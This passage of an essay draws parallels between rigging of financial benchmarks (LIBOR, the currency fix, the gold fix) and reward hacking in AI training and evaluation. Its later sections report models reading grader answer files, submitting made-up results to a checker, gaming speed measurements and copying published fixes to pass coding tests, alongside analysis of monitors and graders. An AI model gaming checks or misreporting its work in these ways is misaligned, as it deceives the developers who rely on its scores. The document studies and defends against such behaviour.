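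A bank that only wanted to look healthy would have had no reason to care where the fourth-lowest submission was, so the pattern points to trading positions as the motive. The pattern is also too widespread to be the work of a few traders at a few banks. But Snider and Youle found no sign of one lasting cartel, and their simulations suggest an average distortion of only just over half a basis point.

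In a separate chapter, Youle estimated that trading positions left the rate largely accurate from 2005 until late 2007 and about eight basis points too low from then to 2009. The crisis increased how far a single bank could move the rate. One bank can move the average by at most an eighth of the gap between the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest submissions. Before the crisis, that gap averaged about 3.4 basis points, so the limit was about 0.4 basis points. In the months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the gap averaged 48 basis points, which raised the limit to 6.

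Youle also calculated that a median would have removed nearly all of the downward bias, assuming the banks knew about the change and adapted to it. But if one bank is fairly sure that its submission will be the middle one, a median gives it more power than an average of eight submissions would.

### A second stake: looking healthy

From September 2007, as lending for longer than overnight nearly stopped in London, banks had a second stake in their submissions because they wanted to look healthy. On 3 September, a Bloomberg columnist asked why Barclays' submissions were the highest on the panel in three currencies. The FSA found that less senior managers ordered lower submissions because senior managers were worried about such coverage.

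On 29 November 2007, for example, a Barclays submitter wanted to enter 5.50 percent for one-month dollar LIBOR. The bank could see an offer in the market at 5.60. His managers, worried about the press, discussed it on a conference call and had him enter 5.30, the same rate as another bank. Five days later he wrote to a manager that Barclays and the rest of the panel were "being seen to be contributing patently false rates". After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, managers told submitters to match the other banks. Barclays' six-month submission fell by 33 basis points in one business day and its twelve-month submission by 46.

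These distortions were far larger than the one or two basis points that traders usually asked for, and the condition may explain why. A journalist who wanted to know how Barclays was doing looked at Barclays' own submission, not at the average. The submission therefore had a weight of one for the bank's reputation, compared with at most an eighth in the average. Trimming did not reduce the weight for reputation, and neither would a median or a larger panel. The risk was also lower, since there were few real loans to compare the figure with. Because banks wanted to avoid standing out, each low submission also made it more uncomfortable for the others to be honest.

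Traders' positions could create the opposite incentive. On 12 September 2007, the Barclays submitter said that the derivatives traders wanted a high three-month rate, with "about a couple of million dollars a basis point" at stake, and that he didn't know how much longer he could keep it up.

Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, tried to separate the two stakes using only the three-month dollar submissions. A trading position gives a bank a reason to misreport only when its submission is likely to affect the average, which changes the shape of the distribution of its submissions. Concern for reputation lowers all its submissions. Using this difference, Bonaldi estimated that LIBOR was at least 2 basis points too low in the year before Lehman's failure, 22 in the rest of 2008, and 7 to 8 in 2009 and 2010, mostly because of concern for reputation.

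To get these numbers, Bonaldi had to assume that the banks on the panel had the same borrowing costs on average. A bank that could borrow more cheaply than the rest would therefore appear to be lying. Bonaldi dropped the assumption in a second version and still found that reputation mattered more, but that version could not be used to estimate how far LIBOR was from its true level.

Another reason the estimates are probably too low is that Bonaldi's method treats the bank that shaded its submissions least for reputation as if it had not done so at all. Until the end of 2008 that bank was Barclays, and the FSA's evidence shows that Barclays was shading its submissions too.

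This conflicts with Youle, who attributed about eight basis points to trading positions. When Bonaldi left reputation out of the model, the results were similar to Youle's, so some of the eight basis points may be due to reputation. Youle had tried to prevent this by allowing each bank a separate average level of misreporting in each quarter, but that would miss changes within a quarter, such as the one after Lehman collapsed.

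Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, found evidence of both motives in submissions from 2001 through 2012. They used share prices to estimate roughly each bank's position without access to its books, since a bank's shares should tend to do better when LIBOR rises if the bank gains from the rise. The evidence was stronger for banks that regulators later punished, and it disappeared after investigations began in 2010.

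Bonaldi, by contrast, found little or no sign of distortion before September 2007, but Bonaldi's estimate for the two years before the crisis was 0.6 basis points, close to Snider and Youle's half a basis point. Traders at many banks could have been asking for favours almost daily, often in opposite directions, without moving the average rate much. Half a basis point was still worth $1 million to the Barclays desk on a day like 13 March 2006.

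### Reforms that made an attack less worthwhile

The British Bankers' Association had a chance to remove the reputational stake in 2008. In June it proposed looking for ways to avoid the stigma of a high submission. The banks replied that their submissions were honest. There was little support for change, and in August the association kept the existing process. Barclays' reply came from a manager who had been telling submitters since the previous November to lower their figures. Barclays began lowering its submissions again when conditions worsened in September.

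Since April 2013, the administrator has published individual submissions only after three months, when a high figure is out of date. The delay also helps a trader who wants to move the rate, because outsiders can no longer spot an odd submission on the day. Youle thought it a sensible compromise. Permanent secrecy would make lying safer, but immediate publication makes it easier for banks to coordinate, because a trader who has asked another bank for a favour can check the same day whether he got it.

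Reformers also dropped less popular currencies and maturities, including the Australian dollar rate, which was the easiest to move of the three in Eisl and colleagues' study. *Manipulation of reference interest rates* (2013), from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, reported a similar plan to keep EURIBOR only for the most common maturities. This removed rates with small panels or few real loans behind them, but it did not reduce what a trader could gain by moving three-month dollar LIBOR, to which much of the money was tied.

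It also did not prevent collusion. University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reported that groups of large banks could have colluded, and that the rates were still vulnerable to this after the reforms.

A more direct way to cut a trader's stake is to limit the size of the position. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, worked out when limits are necessary for reference prices built from trades, where a trader has to buy or sell the real asset to move the price. The need for a limit depends on the trader's "capacity share", roughly how much of the market's response to a price change comes from that trader. In Zhang's model, a trader with a share of one tenth who holds contracts on 1,000 barrels of oil will buy about 100 extra barrels to push up the price.

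Zhang estimated that the largest trader's share ranged from about a tenth to a third across American futures markets. When the share is a tenth, the contracts can be about ten times as large as the trade in the asset before manipulation becomes a serious problem, but when it is a third, they can't be much larger than that trade. A regulator could use such estimates to set position limits in advance, instead of waiting to find incriminating emails.

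### When one grader decides

The same condition applies to AI training, but no one has to calculate whether an exploit is worthwhile, because training selects for exploits that score better than honest attempts.

In the usual setup, a single grader decides whether an attempt passes. That grader carries all the weight, so fooling it changes the whole score. The effort needed to fool it offers little protection, since a false success may take a few lines of code when the real one takes hours of work.

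Suppose a model honestly solves a hard task 30 percent of the time, while an exploit passes 95 percent of the time unless a monitor catches it. If a caught exploit scores zero, the monitor has to catch more than 68 percent of exploits for solving the task honestly to score higher on average. On an easy task that the model solves 90 percent of the time, catching just over 5 percent is enough. The gain from cheating is the difference between the two success rates, so it grows as the task gets harder.

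Developers can change the other terms. If a caught exploit scores −1 instead of 0, the monitor needs to catch only a third of exploits on the hard task. If an honest failure scores half a point, the expected score for honest work rises from 0.30 to 0.65, and the monitor needs to catch only about 32 percent, even without the extra penalty. This second change is the closest to cutting a bank's stake, because it narrows the gap between failing and seeming to succeed. But a model may learn to give up early and take the half point.

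Using several graders reduces the weight of each. Suppose an exploit has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one grader, and the score depends on a majority of five. If the graders make mistakes independently, the exploit's chance of success falls to about 16 percent. If the graders are five copies of the same model, they will mostly make the same mistakes, so the chance stays near 30 percent.

### Harder tasks and hardened environments

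Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on work such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or oversight. In one task, the model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. The honest route took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps by finding a file meant for the grader that listed the answers and copying them. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program only looked for a results file and a model file, and submitted made-up results with an empty model.

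Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and some decoys, but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
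| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The samples were small, so the rises for the two Claude models could be due to chance. But chance is a much weaker explanation for all 13 moving in the same direction, as the condition predicts. The models sometimes made the comparison explicitly in their written reasoning. One considered changing how its program's speed was measured and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

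Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a sharp jump at the fifth step. That was the first step where the grader used hidden data, so the model could no longer check its own work. Thaman's explanation is that models are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't check whether an honest answer is right. If so, hiding the test makes some exploits harder but also makes the reward for honest work less certain.

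Incentives alone do not explain how often models exploited the tasks. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model and faced the same tasks, but V3 exploited them in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. The two differed in other ways too, so the gap is strong evidence that their training as a whole made a difference, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone did.

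Thaman then hardened the environment against cheating by moving the grader's files out of the model's reach, protecting the scoring code, verifying each step and rejecting badly formed answers. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Part of that fall was inevitable, because the model could no longer read the answer files. Thaman's software also detected only the kinds of exploit it had rules for, so it could have missed subtler ones. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the measures reduced detected exploits without making honest work noticeably harder. LIBOR had no equivalent safeguard, because submitters had to produce the number themselves, so it couldn't be kept out of their reach.

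### People who slant their feedback

Human raters can also have a stake in a model. Someone who compares answers for a developer might exaggerate their preferences to pull the model towards their own politics or taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies when a training method is strategyproof, meaning that it gives raters no reason to exaggerate.

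They assumed that each rater values certain features of an answer, and that the developer wants the model that is best for the raters on average. Under existing methods, a single dishonest rater could, in the worst case, make the result almost worthless for everyone. In their example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that no rater actually cares about.

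Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the benefit it delivers. A theorem about voting holds that a rule which never rewards dishonest votes must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that the same limit applies when a model is trained on raters' judgments. With *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the benefit that the best model would give, or one percent with 100 raters.

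Their solution is to use a median and accept a small incentive to lie. Suppose five raters want a model's formality, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The average is 5.4, and the rater who wants 9 can raise it to 5.6 by claiming to want 10. The median is 5, and the same claim doesn't change it. That rater could move the median only by claiming to want less than 5, which would make the model less formal.

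The full method estimates what each rater values, takes the median across raters for each feature, and picks the model that does best under the least favourable estimate that still fits the data. It works if the developer can adjust each feature independently, which may not be true of a real language model. If the comparisons cover the possible answers well, the upper limit on the remaining incentive to lie falls by roughly half when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

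A median gives this protection because raters want the result their honest answers describe. But the LIBOR trader whose bank was at 5.12 wanted the lowest rate possible, so it was worth moving the bank's submission from the top half of the panel to the bottom, which lowered the median. Paid raters could do the same. If a client pays the rater whose honest answer is 9 to make the model less formal, that rater can claim to want 0, and the median drops from 5 to 4.

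## References built from real trades and rewards built from executed tests

A LIBOR submitter could change the bank's figure by typing a different number, which cost nothing. If an administrator calculates a reference from completed trades, anyone who wants to move it has to trade, often at a bad price. This is a good reason to prefer real trades, but dealers still tried to rig the four o'clock currency fix, which already used them. The FCA later noted that misconduct had affected references with quite different methods, including LIBOR, the currency fix and the London gold fix.

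### Pushing the fix with clients' orders

Suppose a fund wants to exchange £400 million for dollars. Before 4pm, it can ask a bank to buy the pounds at the fix rate, whatever that turns out to be. The bank then sells the pounds in the market, and its profit in dollars is

Q × (M − F),

where *Q* is the number of pounds, *M* is the average price at which the bank sells them and *F* is the fix. A bank that sells evenly through the window will get an average price close to the fix and roughly break even.

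The bank can do better by selling some of the pounds early. Say the pound is at $1.6040 at a quarter to four. The bank sells £100 million at that price, then sells the other £300 million so aggressively during the window that the market falls. If those later sales average $1.6000 and the fix is also $1.6000, the bank breaks even on them and makes £100 million × $0.0040 = $400,000 on the early sale. The fund would have received another $1.6 million if the rate had stayed at $1.6040, so the bank gains only a quarter of what the fund loses. The rest goes to whoever bought the £300 million at the lower prices.

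A trader without client orders could also sell £300 million to push the rate down, but would then have to buy the pounds back, probably at a higher price once the market recovered. The bank avoids that cost because it had to sell its client's pounds anyway. Basing the rate on real trades therefore deters a dealer less than an outsider.

The client's order also gives the bank an innocent explanation for trading around the fix. In its 2014 notice against HSBC, the FCA accepted that a bank may trade around the fix to cover its risk, that this trading can move the rate, and that the bank may profit from it. Misconduct begins when the bank trades in order to move the rate. The FSB traced much of the concern about the fix to dealers' incentives when trading around it.

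### HSBC's sterling trades

The FCA described one day's trading in detail, without giving the date. At 3.25pm, an HSBC trader told a trader at another bank, Firm A, that he had client orders to sell £400 million at the fix. Firm A soon had orders to sell £150 million. The HSBC trader wrote "Lets go", then asked a contact at Firm C to find out who else was selling. Firm C had £83 million to sell and Firm B had £40 million.

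Shortly before the window opened, Firm A traded directly with a buyer, Firm E, then told HSBC that it had probably removed the main buyer and still had £90 million to sell. Traders called this "clearing the decks". It left HSBC with a larger share of the trading in the window and one fewer firm trading in the opposite direction, though the balance between buying and selling stayed the same because Firm A's remaining sales and Firm E's remaining purchases fell by the same amount. In other cases, several traders passed their orders to one person, who could time the sales better than a group could, or they sold more than their clients' orders required.

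HSBC sold £381 million between 3.32pm and 4.01pm. It sold about £70 million of this before the window opened, while the pound fell from $1.6044 to $1.6009. In the first five seconds of the window, it offered another £101 million, and the best bid fell from $1.6009 to $1.6000. HSBC kept selling, and the bid stayed between $1.6000 and $1.6005 for the rest of the minute. The fix was $1.6003.

During the one-minute window, HSBC sold a total of £311 million and accounted for 51 percent of the pounds sold against dollars on the Reuters platform. By comparison, a single bank in the dollar LIBOR average had a weight of one eighth.

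HSBC made about $162,000. The FCA did not break this figure down, but the early sales could account for nearly all of it. If HSBC sold that £70 million halfway between $1.6044 and $1.6009, it made

£70 million × ($1.60265 − $1.6003) = $164,500

on those pounds and roughly broke even on the others.

It is harder to say how much of the fall HSBC caused. Most of it came before the window, when HSBC sold only £70 million over almost half an hour, and the FCA said HSBC made those sales to take advantage of a fall it expected. The drop in the first five seconds of the window is better evidence that HSBC pushed the rate down, because it coincided with HSBC's offers of £101 million.

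HSBC moved the underlying price with real trades. WM recorded the prices of those trades and nobody falsified a record, so an auditor who compared the fix with the trades would have found nothing wrong. After the LIBOR settlements of 2012, HSBC reviewed the references it was involved in but gave priority to those built from submissions. The FCA found that HSBC never properly dealt with the conflict of interest on its currency desk.

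### A payout that depended on 46 cents

A contract's payout can make it worthwhile to move a benchmark even when doing so is expensive. On 28 June 2012, the day after Barclays settled over LIBOR, Barclays trader Daniel Plunkett was managing an option on gold. The bank would owe a customer $3.9 million if that afternoon's gold fix was above $1,558.96 an ounce, and nothing for that date if it was below.

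Five banks set the gold fix in an auction by conference call. The chairman proposed a price, and each bank said how many bars (about 400 ounces each) it wanted to buy or sell. The chairman lowered the price if the banks together wanted to sell many more bars than they wanted to buy, and raised it if the reverse was true. Once the difference was 50 bars or less, he could declare the price fixed.

The evening before the auction, when gold was trading well above $1,570, Plunkett emailed colleagues that he hoped for "a mini puke to 1558". The auction opened at $1,562, and the price soon fell to $1,556 because of heavy selling in gold futures, which the FCA found had nothing to do with him. The price then rose to $1,558.50, just below the level at which Barclays would have to pay.

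| Time | Plunkett's action | Bars wanted | Bars offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06pm | Orders a sale of 100 to 150 bars | 155 | 345 |
| 3.07pm | Withdraws the order | 155 | 215 |
| Before 3.09pm | None, but other orders change | 155 | 45 |
| 3.09pm | Orders a sale of 150 bars | 155 | 145 |

Plunkett's first order made a price rise less likely, but it left so many bars on offer that the chairman would probably have lowered the price and continued the auction. He withdrew it to bring the two sides close enough for the price to be final. Then several sellers dropped out, and with gold futures trading at about $1,560, the chairman's next price would probably have been above the threshold. Plunkett sold 150 bars, and a minute later the chairman fixed the price at $1,558.50, 46 cents below the threshold.

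Plunkett then bought back the 60,000 ounces at a higher price and lost about $114,000, or $1.90 an ounce. His trading book gained $1.75 million, its share of the money that Barclays no longer owed.

An ordinary contract would not have justified that cost. The option had a notional value of about $43 million, or roughly 27,600 ounces of gold. If Barclays had owed the customer the market price of that much gold, keeping the fix at $1,558.50 instead of $1,560 would have saved it about $41,000. With the option, $3.9 million depended on the same $1.50 difference.

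The sale at 3.09pm was real, so Plunkett moved the underlying price. His withdrawn order is closer to the fake offers that brokers made for Trader A, although the auction's rules let participants withdraw orders at any time. The customer noticed how close the price was and asked for an explanation almost immediately. Plunkett blamed the futures market and did not mention his own orders. Barclays eventually paid the customer in full, and the FCA fined the bank £26 million for its failings.

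Stop-loss orders, which an HSBC trader called "free money", create similar thresholds in currency trading. A client might tell a bank to buy pounds once the rate reaches a certain level. If the bank buys pounds first and pushes the rate up to that level, it can sell them to the client at a profit.

### Splitting trades

Because the currency fix ignored the size of each trade, a manipulator could gain influence by splitting a large order into many small ones.

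An administrator could give larger trades more weight, but most ways of doing so have the same weakness. Suppose each trade's weight is the square root of its size in millions. A £100 million trade then has a weight of 10, but the same order split into a hundred £1 million trades has a total weight of 100. Splitting makes no difference only if

w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b),

which means that the weight has to be proportional to size. This gives the volume-weighted average price: multiply each price by the amount traded, add up the results and divide by the total amount.

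*Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) shows that a volume-weighted average is the best choice among unbiased weighted averages if the administrator can't detect or deter traders from splitting a trade into smaller ones. A large order can still distort that average. If WM had used a volume-weighted average of the Reuters trades on HSBC's day, HSBC's sales would have had about half the total weight.

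### Mean, trimmed mean or median

The best average also depends on what it costs a manipulator to change a price. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A variable cost grows with the size of the change, because a bigger change takes a bigger trade. A fixed cost applies to each price the manipulator changes, however small the change.

Suppose 100 prices are all the same and a manipulator wants to raise their average by 1. The table gives the cheapest way to do this under three assumptions about the cost of raising one price by *q*. The trimmed mean drops the 25 highest and 25 lowest prices, the same proportions that the old dollar LIBOR dropped.

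| Cost of raising one price by *q* | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| q² | 100 | 75 | 51 |
| 12 | 12 | 312 | 600 |
| 12 + q² | 693 | 800 | 663 |

In the first row, large changes are disproportionately expensive, so the manipulator makes many small ones. To move the mean by 1, the manipulator raises all 100 prices by 1, but raising 51 of them is enough to move the median by 1. In the second row, a large change costs no more than a small one. The manipulator can move the mean by 1 by raising a single price by 100, but has to change half the prices to move the median. In the last row, where both costs matter, the trimmed mean is the most expensive to move.

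More generally, when the prices start out identical and fixed costs are large enough, the best share to drop from each end is

τ = ½ × (1 − c′(2Δ) / c̄(2Δ)).

Δ is the intended shift in the reference, c′ is the marginal cost of changing one price, and c̄ is the total cost of that change divided by its size. In the last row, Δ is 1, c′(2) is 4 and c̄(2) is 16/2 = 8, so τ is one quarter. As the fixed cost rises, τ approaches one half, which gives the median.

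Hernando-Veciana uses this to explain why financial references usually rely on means, while medians are common in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain automatically lend money and sell collateral. These programs need a published price, called an oracle. A manipulator on a blockchain may have to pay a large fee to get a trade of any size into the right place in the queue, but can often borrow cheaply to make the trade very large. At Mango Markets, a lending platform, a trader spent $10 million to inflate the price of a token, used the token as collateral to borrow more than $116 million, and defaulted.

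The contrast between the two kinds of finance is less sharp than Hernando-Veciana suggests. The paper counts the four o'clock currency fix as a mean, but *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a study for the FCA, confirms that the fix's two components are medians.

Those medians gave little protection against HSBC. A median works well against a few odd prices in an otherwise normal minute, but HSBC's selling lowered the market price in the first five seconds and the price stayed low, so most of the later snapshots recorded the lower price.

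Hernando-Veciana also shows that an administrator should give less weight to prices that are cheap to move, such as those from quiet periods when a small order can shift the market.

### From one minute to five

On 15 February 2015, WM widened the window for the main currencies from one minute to five, following the FSB's advice. The new window runs from 3.57.30 to 4.02.30pm. Evans and colleagues studied the effects using Reuters trading platform records that identified who made each trade.

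They tested the fix's resistance to manipulation by adding five badly wrong prices to simulated trading. The errors moved the five-minute fix about half as far as the one-minute fix, but both moved by less than a basis point because the medians already limited the errors' effect. The simulation also assumed that a false trade had no effect on later prices, so it did not test what HSBC had done.

Their data on trading volume allow a rough estimate for a case like HSBC's. A longer window dilutes a dealer's orders only if other people trade more in it. In the three months after the change, sterling-dollar trading in the window rose by about 30 percent relative to the early afternoon, although the window was five times as long. If total trading had grown by that much on HSBC's day and the bank's own sales had stayed the same, its share would have fallen from 51 to 39 percent.

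The change made the fix harder to match. A manager whose fund tracks an index valued at the fix wants to trade as close to that rate as possible. Evans and colleagues found that, for sterling against the dollar, the typical gap between the average price of all trades in the window and the published fix rose from 0.81 to 6.71 basis points. On a £100 million order, that is about £67,000, up from £8,000. The gap can be positive or negative, so it should roughly average out over many days, but the manager still has to explain it.

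Traders can reduce the gap by spreading an order across the window. In another simulation, splitting an order into five trades cut the typical gap by about 60 percent. But the platform's minimum trade was one million pounds, euros or Australian dollars, so smaller participants often could not split their orders. After the change, less currency was also available at the best price, and the difference between buying and selling prices widened slightly.

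The study's evidence that the fix became more representative is mixed. Its summary says it did, but its statistical tests found no change in how far the fix was from the day's average price. One sign of manipulation did disappear. From 2012 to 2014, price moves before the fix tended to reverse afterwards, as one would expect after a temporary push, but from 2015 they generally did not. The longer window may have helped, but so may Bloomberg's exposure of the collusion in June 2013 and the fines regulators imposed on five banks in November 2014. The study did not try to separate these causes.

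Later research treated the length of the window as more important than the formula. According to The Full FX's *FX Fixes*, Johannes Muhle-Karbe and Roel Oomen found that a very short window costs clients too much, while a very long one makes it unprofitable for dealers to cover their risk. Lambert's *Want Change at the Fix?* (2022) reported that most users who responded to the fix administrator's 2022 consultation thought five minutes was "about right".

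### When there are too few trades

Sterling and dollars trade constantly, but banks seldom lent to one another for three or six months. In 2013 IOSCO published principles for financial references which, as Evans and colleagues summarise them, called for transparent methods, observable trades between independent parties, and a design suited to the size of the market. The principles also ranked the data an administrator might use, roughly in this order:

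1. The submitters' own completed trades, if the reference relies on submissions.
2. Other completed trades in the same market.
3. Completed trades in related markets.
4. Firm bids and offers, which another trader could accept.
5. Other market information and expert judgement.

The principles allowed an administrator to rely on judgement on days when trades were scarce, as long as the reference was based on a functioning market.

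Some references could move up this list fairly easily. The FCA's *Benchmark regulation and market quality* describes how a widely used reference for interest-rate swaps switched from a panel of banks to market data in March 2015. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that swaps became easier to trade afterwards, perhaps because the new method was more transparent.

LIBOR was much harder to reform. Its new administrator, ICE Benchmark Administration, introduced a "waterfall" of methods in 2018 and 2019. A bank with enough recent borrowing from suitable lenders submitted a volume-weighted average of the rates on those trades. If it had too little, it could adjust older trades for changes in the market or estimate a rate from trades at neighbouring maturities. If that was not possible either, it used expert judgement, following a method agreed in advance. The waterfall left submitters less discretion,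 but they still relied on judgement for the days and maturities with the least evidence.

When Andrew Bailey called for markets to leave LIBOR in July 2017, he showed how serious the shortage of trades was. For one combination of currency and maturity, about a dozen banks had together made only 15 trades of potentially suitable size in all of 2016. Those banks would have made about 3,000 submissions that year, so at most one in 200 could have relied on a trade from the same day.

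Requiring real trades in such a market could have made manipulation easier. Suppose a bank took the only three-month loan of the day, for $50 million, and deliberately paid five basis points too much. The extra interest would be

$50 million × 0.0005 × ¼ = $6,250.

If the reference were a volume-weighted average of that day's trades, it would rise by the full five basis points. A desk that had $80 billion resetting, like the one at Barclays, but whose position gained from a higher rate, would make $10 million. Under the old method, the bank could have moved the average of eight submissions by only an eighth of any change in its own submission.

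### Overnight rates in place of LIBOR

Regulators eventually chose reference rates from markets with far more trading. The American replacement for LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), measures the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the volume-weighted median rate on more than a trillion dollars of loans a day. Britain adopted SONIA, a rate for overnight sterling borrowing without collateral, and the euro area introduced a similar overnight rate.

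These rates are much harder to rig, but they don't measure what LIBOR did. Someone who lends to a bank for three months risks the bank failing and gives up the use of the money for that time. LIBOR included compensation for both, while an overnight loan backed by government bonds involves very little of either.

The difference matters most in a crisis. Suppose a bank has lent a company $100 million at a floating rate, and worries about banks raise its borrowing costs by three percentage points for three months. The bank pays an extra $750,000. Under a LIBOR loan, much of that cost would have passed to the company. Under a SOFR loan, the bank loses some of that protection and bears the cost itself, unless the overnight rate also rises.

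The lack of trades may not be the only reason LIBOR ended. Medlin (2023), in *The Political Economy of LIBOR's Demise*, argues that the United States also wanted to stop depending on a rate that a private association in London produced, mostly from European banks' submissions. During the 2008 crisis, LIBOR moved far from the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which weakened the Fed's control over borrowing costs. On this account, IOSCO's preference for real trades discredited LIBOR, American penalties made banks less willing to support it, and the new national rates made it possible to leave. Medlin's argument helps explain why central banks took over the replacements, but the shortage of trades would have been a problem whoever ran LIBOR.

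### Passing a test with somebody else's fix

For AI models that write software, the closest thing to a completed trade is an executed test. A model has to produce something that passes the test and can't merely claim that its program works.

A model that passes a coding test may not have worked out the solution itself. SWE-bench Pro tests models on real software problems, many of which programmers have already solved in public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a June 2026 audit by the company behind Cursor, a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. It concluded that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out.

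The model usually found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. Sometimes it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the later change that fixed the bug. In a task from a related evaluation, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with a newer copy of the program. The bug didn't appear, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and looked for the fix.

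Cursor then removed the project history and blocked almost all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the model had copied 63 percent of its successes, copied fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its original score and its own solutions for 32. Assuming it could still solve the tasks it had solved itself, it must also have solved about three quarters of the copied ones once it could no longer look up the fixes, so much of the copying was on tasks it could do anyway.

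Closing off the answers also changed the ranking of models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar evaluation that covers more programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Score with open access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
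| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 appears to be almost 15 points better than Opus 4.6 with open access, but the difference is only 6 points with restricted access. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, drops from third to last of the six models. It also had the largest fall in the study on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor had a commercial reason not to publish that result, which makes it more credible.

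The comparison is imperfect because blocking the internet also keeps a model from reading ordinary documentation, so part of the fall may come from losing that help rather than losing access to answers. Copying also depended on the instructions, with models trying it more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed the later project history from their own files.

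The copied programs fixed the bugs, so the test passes were genuine. But the scores no longer measured whether the model could fix a bug that nobody had solved before. For a user who only wants working software, finding an existing fix may be the best thing a model can do.

This makes access hard to restrict. HSBC pushed the rate with orders it needed for legitimate business, and coding models find answers with the same tools they need for ordinary work. Removing those tools makes a score harder to inflate, but it also makes the evaluation less like the job, much as the longer window made the currency fix harder to match.

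### Measuring cheating with impossible tests

To estimate how often a model cheats, a developer can give it tests that it can't pass honestly. For example, the instructions might say that a function should return 4, while the test expects 5. A model that follows the instructions will fail, so a model that passes must have ignored them, edited the test or found some other way around the task.

This gives a much clearer signal than an ordinary score, but it works only for evaluation. If a developer trained a model on such tasks, cheating would be the only way to earn reward, as it was the only way to raise a score on the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident.

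Another approach is to keep some tests hidden. A model that writes special code for the visible tests should then fail the hidden ones. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking and found that hidden tests added very little, while a language model acting as a judge was highly effective in clear cases. Executed tests check only what a program does, whereas a judge can also see that its code contains a list of the expected answers. Human judgement plays a similar role in the currency cases, where the prices looked normal but the traders' messages revealed the plan.

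Scoring rules can also create a threshold like the one in Plunkett's option. Suppose a program passes nine of ten tests but earns reward only if it passes all ten. Writing special code for the last test then raises its score from 0 to 1. If each test earned partial credit, the same trick would add only 0.1. Partial credit makes that exploit less valuable, but it also rewards programs that handle the easy cases and skip the hard ones.

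### When good tests are scarce

More independent tests make a reward more reliable, much as more trades make a reference more reliable. A faulty program that gives the right answer for 90 percent of possible inputs has a 35 percent chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests, but only about a 0.5 percent chance of passing fifty. If one person wrote all fifty and overlooked the same unusual case each time, the extra tests add much less protection, just as fifty trades by one dealer are weaker evidence about a market than fifty trades by different people.

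Good tests are hard to produce even for ordinary software. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which makes Cursor's results harder to interpret. If a test rejects correct programs, a model may be able to pass only by copying the published fix, so restricting access to that fix lowers the score for a reason that has little to do with ability. A model can also pass with an incomplete program if the test is too lenient.

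Developers can ask a model to write more tests, but some of those will be wrong as well. Running each new test against a known correct solution will expose tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, a developer also has to run them against known faulty programs that contain the kinds of mistakes a model would make.

Banks and funds make new currency trades every day, and nobody can look up tomorrow's prices. A coding task, by contrast, may lose much of its value as a test once its solution is public or has entered a model's training data. Jain therefore prefers evaluations built from private software, though their results are harder for outsiders to check.

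Many useful tasks have no good test. A developer can't run a legal brief or a research plan to see whether it passes. One option is to ask a model or a person to score the work. This is like the last step of the LIBOR waterfall, where banks used judgement because they lacked firmer evidence. The grader then has the most discretion on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to prove.

The other option, which resembles the move to SOFR, is for a developer to train mainly on tasks with plentiful, reliable tests, such as competition mathematics or small programming problems, and hope that the skills carry over. Scores on those tasks may be accurate and hard to manipulate, but they don't measure how well the model writes legal briefs, which is what a lawyer who wants a good brief needs to know.

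## False and selective reports to price publishers and leaderboards

An index built from real trades still depends on someone to report them. American gas companies reported voluntarily, and they could mislead a publisher by inventing deals or by reporting only the real ones that helped them. Checking reported deals against the company's books will expose the invented ones, but every deal in a selective report will pass because it is real.

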